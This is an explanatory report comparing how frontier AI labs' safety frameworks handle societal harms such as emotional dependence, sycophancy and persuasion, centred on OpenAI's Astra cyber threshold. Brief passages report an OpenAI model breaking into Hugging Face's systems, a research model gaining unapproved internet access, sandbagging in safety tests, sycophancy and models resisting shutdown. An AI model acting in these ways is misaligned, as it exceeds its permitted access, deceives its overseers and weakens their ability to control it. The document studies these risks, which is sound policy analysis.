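# How frontier AI labs handle societal harms outside their catastrophic-risk frameworks

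## What do frontier safety frameworks cover, and which harms do they leave out?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Each of the three publishes a safety framework, a policy in which the lab names the extreme risks it tracks and explains what it will do when a model reaches a given capability. Anthropic issued its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December.

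The frameworks cover a few dangers, mainly biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control over AI. Labs write them to prevent severe harm, and OpenAI sets the threshold for this at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Few chatbot users will encounter harm on that scale. They are more likely to encounter a model that flatters them, or to come to rely on it too much. Here, "societal harm" means harm to users or society that the frameworks' thresholds do not cover. This includes persuasion only partly, because the labs disagree about how to classify it.

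### Four kinds of document

A lab's commitments are spread over several documents, and they differ a good deal in what they can oblige the lab to do.

Among a lab's policies, the safety framework is the one that can hold back a model's release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For the most part, OpenAI both sets this requirement and judges whether it has been met. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic calls its own framework voluntary, although laws in California and the European Union now attach some duties to such documents.

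A system card (some labs say "model card") is the report a lab publishes with a model, describing its test results and safeguards. It covers much more than the lab's safety framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers responses to users under 18, health (including mental-health tests with simulated users), false statements, and whether the model obeys restrictions. The assessment under the Preparedness Framework is a separate chapter, and OpenAI has promised to publish those findings with each frontier release. A system card therefore commits a lab to disclosure. A bad result in the Preparedness chapter can delay a model, but the framework attaches no consequence to a bad result in the health chapter.

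Usage policies are rules for customers, which the lab enforces by, for instance, closing accounts. OpenAI turned to such rules when it removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and would monitor for violations after release. This approach suits harms caused by users who break the rules, but it is much less useful when nobody has broken one, as when a lonely person talks to a chatbot for six hours a day.

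The remaining type is the behaviour specification, in which a lab describes how its model ought to act. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, and the company announced an update to it on its *Safety* news page on 29 October 2026. Anthropic uses a constitution to shape Claude's character and conduct. A specification is a target for training. Outsiders can also compare the model's behaviour with it, but a departure from it does not by itself delay a release.

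### How a threshold works: the case of Astra

A capability threshold is a defined level of ability at which a lab must add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI has two for each risk it tracks, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI's framework then requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

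OpenAI had to apply this passage in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Acting on preliminary evidence, it tightened security around the model, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns.

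Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold. The same post describes a two-week pause in other training, which followed a separate incident in which another OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI gave both the threshold and the break-in as reasons for slowing down, so the threshold explains only part of what stopped that month. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

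On 1 September, OpenAI formally found that Astra met the Critical threshold after further tests, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026). The company had restarted the large training run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place, and it now judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a small group of testers would initially have access for advanced cybersecurity work, with a programme for defenders to follow. OpenAI accepted that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Astra was out by 4 September, about a month after the first announcement (Fadilpašić, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra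 model is at cracking cybersecurity*, 2026).

OpenAI continued work on Astra through smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether this counts as the halt its framework required depends on when one thinks OpenAI had "specified" adequate safeguards, which the framework leaves the company to judge. Even so, a sentence in the April 2025 framework gave OpenAI a reason to delay a valuable product and explain itself publicly. The framework has no corresponding sentence about a model that makes its users dependent on it.

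A lab can stop work without a threshold. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI could do the same over a societal harm, but a threshold adds a commitment made before the lab faces the commercial pressure of a launch.

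### Which risks have thresholds

The three labs' lists overlap heavily, with one conspicuous exception at Google.

| Lab | Framework, version and date | Risks with thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Risks include chemical and biological weapons, both known and novel; sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development |
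| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |

OpenAI calls a risk with thresholds a Tracked Category. It also studies Research Categories, which include nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to underperform on purpose in safety tests. Research Categories don't have their own thresholds, though some lead to extra precautions.

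Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also introduced a lower tier, Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that is significant but less than severe. This tier is relevant to societal harms because it shows that a framework can include thresholds for damage short of catastrophe. So far Google has set TCLs only for weapons of mass destruction and for AI research and misalignment, but it says it may add them for other risks.

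Harmful manipulation is the exception. Google's framework includes a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for models whose ability to manipulate people someone could misuse to cause large-scale harm, so it covers part of the problem of persuasion.

The effect of crossing a threshold varies by lab. OpenAI's Critical level also applies during development, as Astra showed. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks and manipulation, Google requires deployment safeguards only before a model goes to outside users. When deciding whether the remaining misuse risk is acceptable, Google may consider what rival models can already do.

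Anthropic has moved further from a fixed stopping point. For each threshold, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists measures the company plans to take itself and more ambitious ones it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer pauses while others press on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, but without that commitment it is harder to hold the company to the policy. That leaves planned protections, public goals and published Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

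These frameworks change often. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, so a newer text may well have replaced version 3.4. OpenAI has announced that its framework needs revision but continues to use it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the planned rewrite on 18 August. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, keeps the old headings, including "Preparedness Assessment", and the old rating scale, so version 2 appears to have remained in force as of mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the card rates both models it covers, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, as Critical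 for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra as High for AI self-improvement.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit emerging legal requirements. It covers harmful manipulation, unlike the Preparedness Framework, which it did not replace.

### The harms outside

Some of the remaining harms arise in conversation, often without anyone intending harm. Emotional dependence is unhealthy attachment to or reliance on a chatbot, as when someone stops seeing friends because the chatbot is easier company. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is true or good for them, such as praising a business plan that will obviously lose the user's savings. Mental-health harm means worsening a user's psychological state or failing to respond safely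 to someone in crisis. A chatbot might agree with a user's delusion that his neighbours are spying on him, or give a suicidal teenager information about methods.

Sycophancy, dependence and delusions can worsen one another. A sycophantic model is pleasant to talk to, which may encourage dependence, and its agreement can strengthen a user's delusions. A lab that tests for each harm separately could miss their combined effect.

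Other harms fall on groups or on society at large. Political persuasion is the use of AI to change people's political beliefs or votes. For example, a campaign might run thousands of private conversations with undecided voters, each tailored to the listener. Bias is an unfair difference in how a model treats or portrays groups of people, such as ranking the same CV lower under a foreign-sounding name. Job loss occurs when, for example, a company replaces its customer-service staff with a model. Environmental harm comes from the electricity, water and materials that AI consumes, as when a new data centre strains a town's water supply. Job loss and environmental harm depend on how widely people use AI and how fast companies build data centres, so no test of a single model before release would measure them well.

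Some experts count harms that the frameworks leave out among the risks of frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) opens with a list of the technology's safety risks that includes both biased outputs that deepen inequality and offensive cyber capabilities.

The labs don't claim that their frameworks are complete, and each framework has a short passage on other risks. Anthropic writes that "our Usage Policy and societal impacts research address other concerns". Google refers to its "suite of AI responsibility and safety practices, which address other risks". OpenAI writes in a footnote, "Our safety stack addresses a broad spectrum of risks". These passages are accurate enough as pointers to other work, but they don't specify which harms are meant or what result would be unacceptable. Readers have to look for that in the labs' other documents, harm by harm.

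### Four levels of treatment

Triage means deciding which harms get a threshold, which get only a test or a safeguard, and which get at most a mention. The results fall into four levels.

| Level of treatment | What the lab takes on | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold that can stop a release | To add safeguards or hold back the model at a stated capability | OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity |
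| A published test with no stated pass mark | To report the result | A sycophancy score in a system card |
| A policy or product safeguard with no published test | To maintain a rule or feature | A ban on political campaigning; a prompt to take a break after a long chat |
| A mention only | Nothing specific | A sentence acknowledging that AI may displace workers |

If a lab addresses one harm in several ways, the highest level applies. The same harm can have different levels at different companies, as persuasion does.

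The order reflects how firmly a lab has committed itself, not how well it protects people. A good product safeguard may protect more people than a test whose score nobody acts on. But outsiders can compare a published score with the next model's, and can ask why a lab released a model that had crossed a threshold, while they usually have only the lab's word that an untested safeguard works.

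## How do labs decide which harms get a threshold?

In April 2025, OpenAI added a five-part test to its Preparedness Framework. A capability becomes a Tracked Category only if the risk it creates meets all five criteria. OpenAI acknowledges that it drew partly on Meta's framework, whose current version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, has four nearly identical criteria. Meta doesn't separately require that a risk be measurable, but it does require a scenario that it can simulate.

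Google and Anthropic describe their choices more loosely than OpenAI does. Google identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets each Critical Capability Level at the minimum ability a model would need to follow one of those paths. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. OpenAI's checklist is easier to test on a harm that the frameworks leave out, such as emotional dependence, which is a useful case because it is so unlike a weapon.

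### Emotional dependence against the five criteria

OpenAI says in its framework that persuasion fails the test, but it does not say whether dependence does. The last column below is therefore one reading of the criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm, enabled by frontier AI | Passes |
| Measurable | Capability tests that closely track the potential for severe harm | Fails at present |
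| Severe | A plausible way for the capability to cause harm on OpenAI's "severe" scale | Arguable |
| Net new | An outcome out of reach, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 | Arguable |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure can remedy | Mostly fails |

The criterion requires only that a causal path be possible, and one is easy to describe. Someone who has drifted away from friends could reach a crisis with nobody to turn to except a model that tends to agree. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) adds a mechanism: someone used to a companion that never argues may find human relationships, with their friction and repair, harder to sustain.

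Dependence is harder to measure than a model's ability to help build a biological weapon. A lab can test for that ability by checking whether the model troubleshoots laboratory procedures correctly. Dependence develops between a model and a person over weeks or months, so a test of the model alone captures only part of it. A lab can score a model's replies in a simulated conversation, but OpenAI's criterion also requires the score to track severe harm closely, and showing that it does takes data on real users over time. Ifländer and colleagues list tests of long conversations and measures of dependency among the field's most urgent needs.

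A large harm can still fail this criterion. OpenAI treats nuclear weapons only as a Research Category, partly because nobody can fully study the risk outside classified settings. Dependence is not a Research Category, although these categories are partly meant to improve measurement.

Whether dependence counts as net new depends on how one reads a parenthesis in OpenAI's criterion. People grew attached to companion chatbots such as Replika before 2021, so the harm is old. But under the parenthesis, an outcome is also new if earlier tools could not have produced it at the same scale or cost, and in 2021 nobody could offer a fluent, attentive companion to a billion people at very little cost. The parenthesis also mentions a "threat actor", a term that fits a terrorist better than a product that people use as intended.

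The last criterion is the hardest for dependence to meet. The harm builds gradually, and a lab can retrain the model, limit long sessions or withdraw a feature, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread. However, Ifländer and colleagues cite research in which users of companion apps grieved when the company altered or shut down the chatbot. The need for a remedy can also go unnoticed. They describe these harms as "self-concealing", because a comforting relationship does not feel like a loss to the person in it.

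OpenAI does not seem to apply the five criteria equally strictly. When it made AI self-improvement a Tracked Category, it called the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. But it also described the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration whose harmful consequences could be hard to predict, which does not fit well with the requirements on measurement and severity. Self-improvement is still worth tracking because it could outpace a lab's ability to deal with every other risk. The checklist therefore leaves room for judgement, which OpenAI could also use for a slower harm.

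### What counts as severe

The severity criterion depends on how each lab defines severity, and the definitions range from exact figures to ordinary adjectives. The comparison below adds three companies to those already discussed, using xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) and Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*.

| Document | Wording on severity or scope | Could a slow, widespread harm fit? |
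|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Yes, on this definition alone: it sets no time limit |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Severe harm, "including" more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident | Not under the figures, though "including" leaves room for other harms |
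| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | "The most severe potential harms", such as existential threats or fundamental destabilisation of global systems | Only if it destabilised society |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | "Severe" harm for Critical Capability Levels, "significant" harm for Tracked Capability Levels | More easily as "significant" |
| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework | "Large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects" | Perhaps on scale, but a separate criterion rules out most gradual harm |
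| xAI, framework of June 2026 | "Significant or severe outcomes", which may affect health, safety, rights or "society as a whole" | Possibly |
| Microsoft, framework of February 2026 | Covers highly capable models and leaves others to a broader governance programme | Unclear, since a less capable model can also foster dependence |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | "Severe risks", with thresholds for capabilities that could do "significant harm to the public if misused" | Not if nobody is misusing the model |

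OpenAI's governance framework sets lower figures than the definition of severe harm in its Preparedness Framework. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the governance framework's figures are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. But the governance framework's figures apply to a single incident, a condition the Preparedness Framework doesn't set, so a slow harm is less likely to reach them.

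Law explains some of the variation, and not only in OpenAI's governance framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (December 2025) included catastrophic risk as California defines it, while the June 2026 version takes its four risk areas from the EU's code of practice. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. This prevents a numerical definition from excluding a new kind of disaster, but it also makes it difficult for an outsider to show that a given harm is bad enough to count. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

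Another obstacle is that many thresholds assume a person with bad intentions, as Amazon's phrase "if misused" suggests. A user who becomes dependent on a chatbot has usually done nothing wrong, so changing the severity figures would not bring such a case under these thresholds.

Labs include some societal harms in their frameworks as warning signs of other risks. xAI measures sycophancy and deception as part of its work on loss of control because it suspects that both could make a model harder to control. This gives xAI a reason to reduce sycophancy, but it does not establish how much is safe for users.

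*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve companies' policies, notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's do not focus solely on catastrophic risk.

### A harm that never happens all at once

Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, about the scale of ChatGPT, and that dependence on it causes one extra grave injury a year for every million users. The rate is hypothetical. The sum is simple:

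1,200 million users × 1 injury per million users per year = 1,200 injuries a year

The number of people gravely injured by dependence passes 2,000 during the second year and reaches 6,000 after five years, a scale that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe. On an average day, however, dependence injures three or four unconnected people, each in a separate incident. Financial losses can add up in the same way. A loss of about $170 per user would total more than $200 billion.

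A harm this thinly spread would also be very hard to detect. Imagine that researchers compare users with similar non-users for a year, and that 100 people in every million suffer an injury of this kind anyway. The researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real effect. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

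where p₁ and p₂ are the yearly injury rates in the two groups. With rates of 101 and 100 per million, n is about 1.6 billion, which is more people than use the chatbot.

If all 1,200 injuries instead fell on the most vulnerable 1% of users, and this group had the same background rate, its rate would double from 100 to 200 per million. A study could detect that increase with about 235,000 people in each comparison group. The same harm can therefore go undetected or be fairly easy to find, depending on whether researchers know whom to study.

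This arithmetic could justify thresholds for too many products. Almost anything that a billion people use injures thousands of them each year, including kitchen knives, which nobody wants to subject to a release threshold. A chatbot may also prevent injuries, for instance by persuading a user to see a doctor. If it prevented two injuries for every one it caused, wider use would make people safer overall. A sensible threshold would therefore have to count net harm, or harm that the lab could reasonably avoid. These problems are a reason to design the threshold carefully, but they don't justify counting only harm that occurs in a single incident.

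### Do the criteria exclude slow harm by design?

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) argues that the criteria need to change because a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable. The paper finds that the framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 categories in a catalogue of AI risks, including over-reliance on AI and loss of human autonomy. This count somewhat overstates the gap because the catalogue puts cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction in a single category, so the remaining three categories may contain much more than an eighth of the danger.

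For the claim about severe harm, Coggins and colleagues cite two philosophers who had been writing about AI catastrophe in general. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms; these harms will interact and do much more damage together than they would separately; and the result will be or lead to a catastrophe. For example, a country with high unemployment and little trust in its news media would probably cope badly with a cyberattack on its power grid.

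These arguments establish less about dependence than the citation might suggest. Bales aims to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, and deliberately focuses on how things might go wrong rather than how AI might help. The arguments also complicate the case for adding thresholds. If the danger lies in the interaction of many harms, dependence, disinformation and unemployment could each stay below their own thresholds while the combination became disastrous.

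The case for treating dependence as potentially severe can be simpler. In the calculation above, the injuries add up to OpenAI's own figure without any interaction or collapse. Bales describes systemic harms that emerge from the actions of many agents, but dependence on a particular chatbot involves one company's product, which that company can change. Dependence is therefore a more natural subject for a lab's threshold than most slow harms.

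Ifländer and colleagues apply the objection to safety tests and training. They separate harm that a single reply can cause, such as a dangerous answer to someone in crisis, from harm that builds over many conversations. Safety tests handle the first kind reasonably well because an examiner can point to the dangerous reply. They can miss the second kind because every message in a dependent relationship may be harmless by itself. Training has the same problem, since human raters judge individual responses and tend to reward warmth and agreement, without scoring the combined effect of a thousand such responses. Some of the harm also falls on partners and friends who never used the chatbot, so a count of injured users would miss them.

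Meta writes that some catastrophic harms may not meet its criteria because they "unfold gradually" or are partly remediable, and that it handles these through other processes. OpenAI's fifth criterion is "instantaneous *or* irremediable", so a slow harm can qualify if no feasible remedy exists. It excludes slow harms that could be remedied. That would be reasonable if labs always applied the remedy, but the exclusion applies even when no one does.

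Labs can also choose to add up small harms, so a harm spread thinly across many victims can still be among the outcomes they try to prevent. Meta, for example, tries to prevent large-scale financial loss from automated scams, including frauds in which the criminal wins a victim's trust before taking the money. No single fraud would be a catastrophe, but Meta counts the total. The main difference between these scams and emotional dependence is that a scam has a criminal behind it.

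### The labs' reply

The labs have answered this jointly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), the Forum describes safety frameworks as especially valuable where a frontier model adds to the risk from existing tools and the consequences for public safety could be severe. It compares this approach with nuclear energy, finance and national security, which all separate manageable risks from those that require exceptional precautions. OpenAI similarly justifies its high bar by arguing that the worst risks should receive attention in proportion to their size.

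Labs have good reasons to reserve thresholds for a few severe harms. Each threshold requires a threat model, tests, safeguards and people who can judge whether the safeguards work. If thirty harms could each halt a release, a lab would have fewer specialists for each, and it might set all thirty limits so loosely that none ever halted one. Severe risks also leave less room for learning from mistakes. If a lab misjudges how much its chatbot encourages emotional dependence, it can correct the next version, but it may not get a second chance if its model helps someone start a pandemic.

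But while the argument supports a short list of catastrophic risks, it does not show that harms off the list should have no level at which the lab must act. The nuclear industry has limits for its manageable risks too. Regulators cap the radiation dose a plant worker may accumulate over a year, although a single day's exposure would rarely do any noticeable harm. They enforce that cap alongside the rules against meltdowns, and it has not obviously distracted them from reactor safety.

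The labs also reply that diffuse harms need different tools. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is a better response to many manipulation risks than testing before it. The argument is stronger for dependence, because the harm takes months to appear and a pre-release test lasts days or weeks. But monitoring doesn't oblige a lab to act on what it finds. For monitoring to work like a threshold, the lab would have to set in advance the level at which it will change the product.

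### Thresholds that might suit slow harms

The most developed option is a lower tier of thresholds. Google already has one in its Tracked Capability Levels, which are less demanding than its main thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. A model that reaches a Tracked Capability Level needs an assessment of remaining risk, while one that reaches a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also scales its safeguards to the danger. Coggins and colleagues similarly recommend that OpenAI require safeguards at a lower level of capability and evaluate many more risks.

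A lower tier for dependence would need a definition of "significant" that two people could apply and agree on. It would also have to cover what a model tends to do, not just what it can do, because almost any fluent model can encourage attachment. Google already considers both tendencies and abilities when it decides whether to accept the risk from a model at its tracked level for misalignment.

In a footnote, Kasirzadeh briefly outlines what setting a critical threshold for social risks would require: estimates of likelihood and impact, evidence on how past risks reached a critical point, agreement among a range of experts, and regular updates as society changes. Kasirzadeh leaves it to other work to decide whether such thresholds are worthwhile. Updating may be the hardest part, because a lab that can revise a threshold as conditions change could also do so when the threshold becomes inconvenient.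 Someone outside the company would probably have to approve the changes.

A lab could also set a limit on measured prevalence, promising to act if more than a stated share of its users showed signs of dependence. The share would have to be small, because at 0.1% a chatbot with 1.2 billion users could have 1.2 million dependent users before the lab had to act. The lab would also need a reliable way to recognise dependence. Ifländer and colleagues warn that asking people how they feel at the time is not enough, because those affected may not see the problem. Finally, the lab would need evidence that the chatbot was causing the dependence, since lonely people may seek out chatbots and a high rate could reflect who the users are.

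Staged releases could help labs test whether a model causes dependence. Meta gives some new models to a limited percentage of users before a full launch, and it includes evidence of risk from these trials in its published reports on catastrophic risk. If the company chose those users at random and followed them for long enough, it could compare their dependence with that of people still using the old model. Following them for long enough would be difficult, because labs release new models every few months.

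Anthropic's threshold for automated research suggests how a lab could act on a harm without waiting for complete proof. The threshold can be met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the doubling. Anthropic would compare the pace both with what it expected and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without significant help from AI. A rule for dependence could also combine a measured trend, a baseline and a modest standard of causation. The lab would have to respond if the rate of dependence among comparable users doubled after a release and the new model was a plausible cause.

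A lab can apply a prevalence limit only once people are using the model, and withdrawing the model at that point may cause distress. To hold back a release, a lab would need a pass mark on a test of long conversations. Setting that mark requires evidence that test scores predict what later happens to users, which labs can get only by measuring outcomes after release. The two kinds of threshold would therefore work best together, with labs using data from one model's users to set the pass mark for the next model.

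## Which labs set a threshold for persuasion and manipulation?

Of the three best-known labs, only Google DeepMind has a threshold for manipulation in its main safety framework. OpenAI had one from December 2023 until April 2025, when it decided persuasion did not belong there. Anthropic deals with manipulation in a separate document, which it wrote to comply with the law.

### OpenAI's persuasion scale

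OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. The category covered a model's ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI graded this ability by the kind of human persuasion a model could match at almost no cost. For example, a political campaign can pay for only a limited number of one-to-one conversations with voters, but a model as convincing as its canvassers could hold millions.

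| Level | The model is as persuasive as... | OpenAI's concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible, because such articles are already common |
| Medium | Typical human writing, such as an op-ed in a reputable newspaper, or a conversation with an ordinary person | Help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and common scams |
| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Dramatic effects on elections |
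| Critical | Nothing human: it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Control of nation-states, theft of secrets, interference with democracy |

OpenAI would release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing one only if it scored High or lower. It released several models that it had rated Medium for persuasion, including GPT-4o and o1.

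The High level would have been hard to apply. Researchers can compare how an op-ed and a model's essay affect volunteers, which is roughly what the Medium level requires. But someone who changes a whole country's politics usually does it through years of speeches, alliances and reputation, which no test before release could reproduce. OpenAI called its definitions of Medium, High and Critical "speculative" and expected to refine them.

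### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category on 15 April 2025, in version 2 of the framework. It said that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", meaning the five-part test, and that many of the challenges need "solutions at a systemic or societal level". As examples, it cited its work with C2PA, which develops a technical standard for recording where media came from, and its support for bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

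The framework doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. Severity is probably not one of them, because sixteen months earlier OpenAI had described a model at the top of the persuasion scale as "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". Persuasion may have been too hard to measure, given how vague the High level was, or its harm too slow, since opinions usually shift over months. The speed objection is debatable, though, because a manipulated election puts someone in office within weeks and a country can rarely hold it again.

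Persuasion may need solutions from society as a whole, but a lab could still set a threshold for it. OpenAI accepts that biological weapons also call for solutions beyond any one company, yet it sets a threshold for them. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology, the company promises to contribute to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

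In some ways the change was smaller than it looked. Version 2 also abolished the Low and Medium levels, which OpenAI said had played no operational role, so ratings like GPT-4o's would have disappeared anyway. In 2023, OpenAI tested social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) under persuasion. Version 2 places it under Long-range Autonomy, a Research Category for models that could carry out something like a cyberattack without human direction. But OpenAI did give up its commitment to measure persuasion before each major release and to hold back a model that reached High until its safeguards were good enough.

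Fortune's report on the change quoted Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue or fold it into its existing rules on model behaviour and use. Krishna cautioned that it was not yet clear how this would work in politics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, criticised the removal more directly.

OpenAI could also have made persuasion a Research Category, a middle course it took with nuclear weapons in the same revision. Those categories cover capabilities that fail the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm, which fairly describes persuasion as OpenAI had presented it in 2023. This would have committed the company to further work on threat models and measurement, and to publishing summaries of its findings where feasible. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive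 its models are, but it made none of those commitments.

### Google's threshold, phrase by phrase

Five months later, on 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, in an update that also covered models resisting shutdown (Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the same update sharpened its Critical Capability Levels to identify the threats that deserve the most rigorous governance. It therefore added manipulation while trying to make its list of threats more selective.

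Under version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must happen over the course of people's interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect additional harm at a severe scale as a result. Google has to use its own judgment to apply nearly every part of this definition.

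Google's threshold requires a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes contexts. This rules out a model that only occasionally persuades someone, but Google does not say how many people must change their minds, or by how much. A model that convinced a million people that a bank was about to fail would not qualify if none of them withdrew any money. The framework does not list the high-stakes contexts, so an outsider cannot tell whether they include, for example, advice about vaccines.

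Read literally, the phrase about interactions covers a voter who changes sides after talking to a chatbot, but not one who changes sides after reading an article that a propagandist wrote with the chatbot's help. Google's general description of the risk is broader and covers any misuse of a highly manipulative model that could reasonably lead to large-scale harm.

Google's threshold concerns *expected* harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the chance of riots that would kill 5,000 people by two percentage points, it would add 100 expected deaths. Google can therefore apply the threshold before any disaster has occurred. It measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a new model cannot stay below the threshold merely because the previous one was just as manipulative. However, Google does not put a number on "severe scale",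 and reasonable estimates of the probability of riots could differ by a factor of ten.

Google labels the threshold "exploratory" because research on manipulation as a severe risk is at an early stage, and it warns that the threshold and its way of assessing the risk may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) used the same label when it published experiments on manipulation in March. The rest of the framework still applies to manipulation, so a model that reached the threshold would need a safety case, and someone with authority inside Google would have to accept the remaining risk before outside release. But a lab can more easily redefine a threshold it has always called provisional. Misalignment was also exploratory until April 2026, when Google merged it into another risk area and wrote out a process for accepting the risk, but manipulation kept the label.

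#### How well Google would guard a manipulative model

For each threshold, Google recommends a level of security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards. For manipulation, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which builds on the second level of a scale from the research organisation RAND and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal or political groups. The extra measures include background checks and round-the-clock incident response.

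Stronger security would slow innovation, and Google gives two reasons against accepting that tradeoff. It expects harm from manipulation to develop relatively slowly, and it believes society has workable defences against large-scale misuse.

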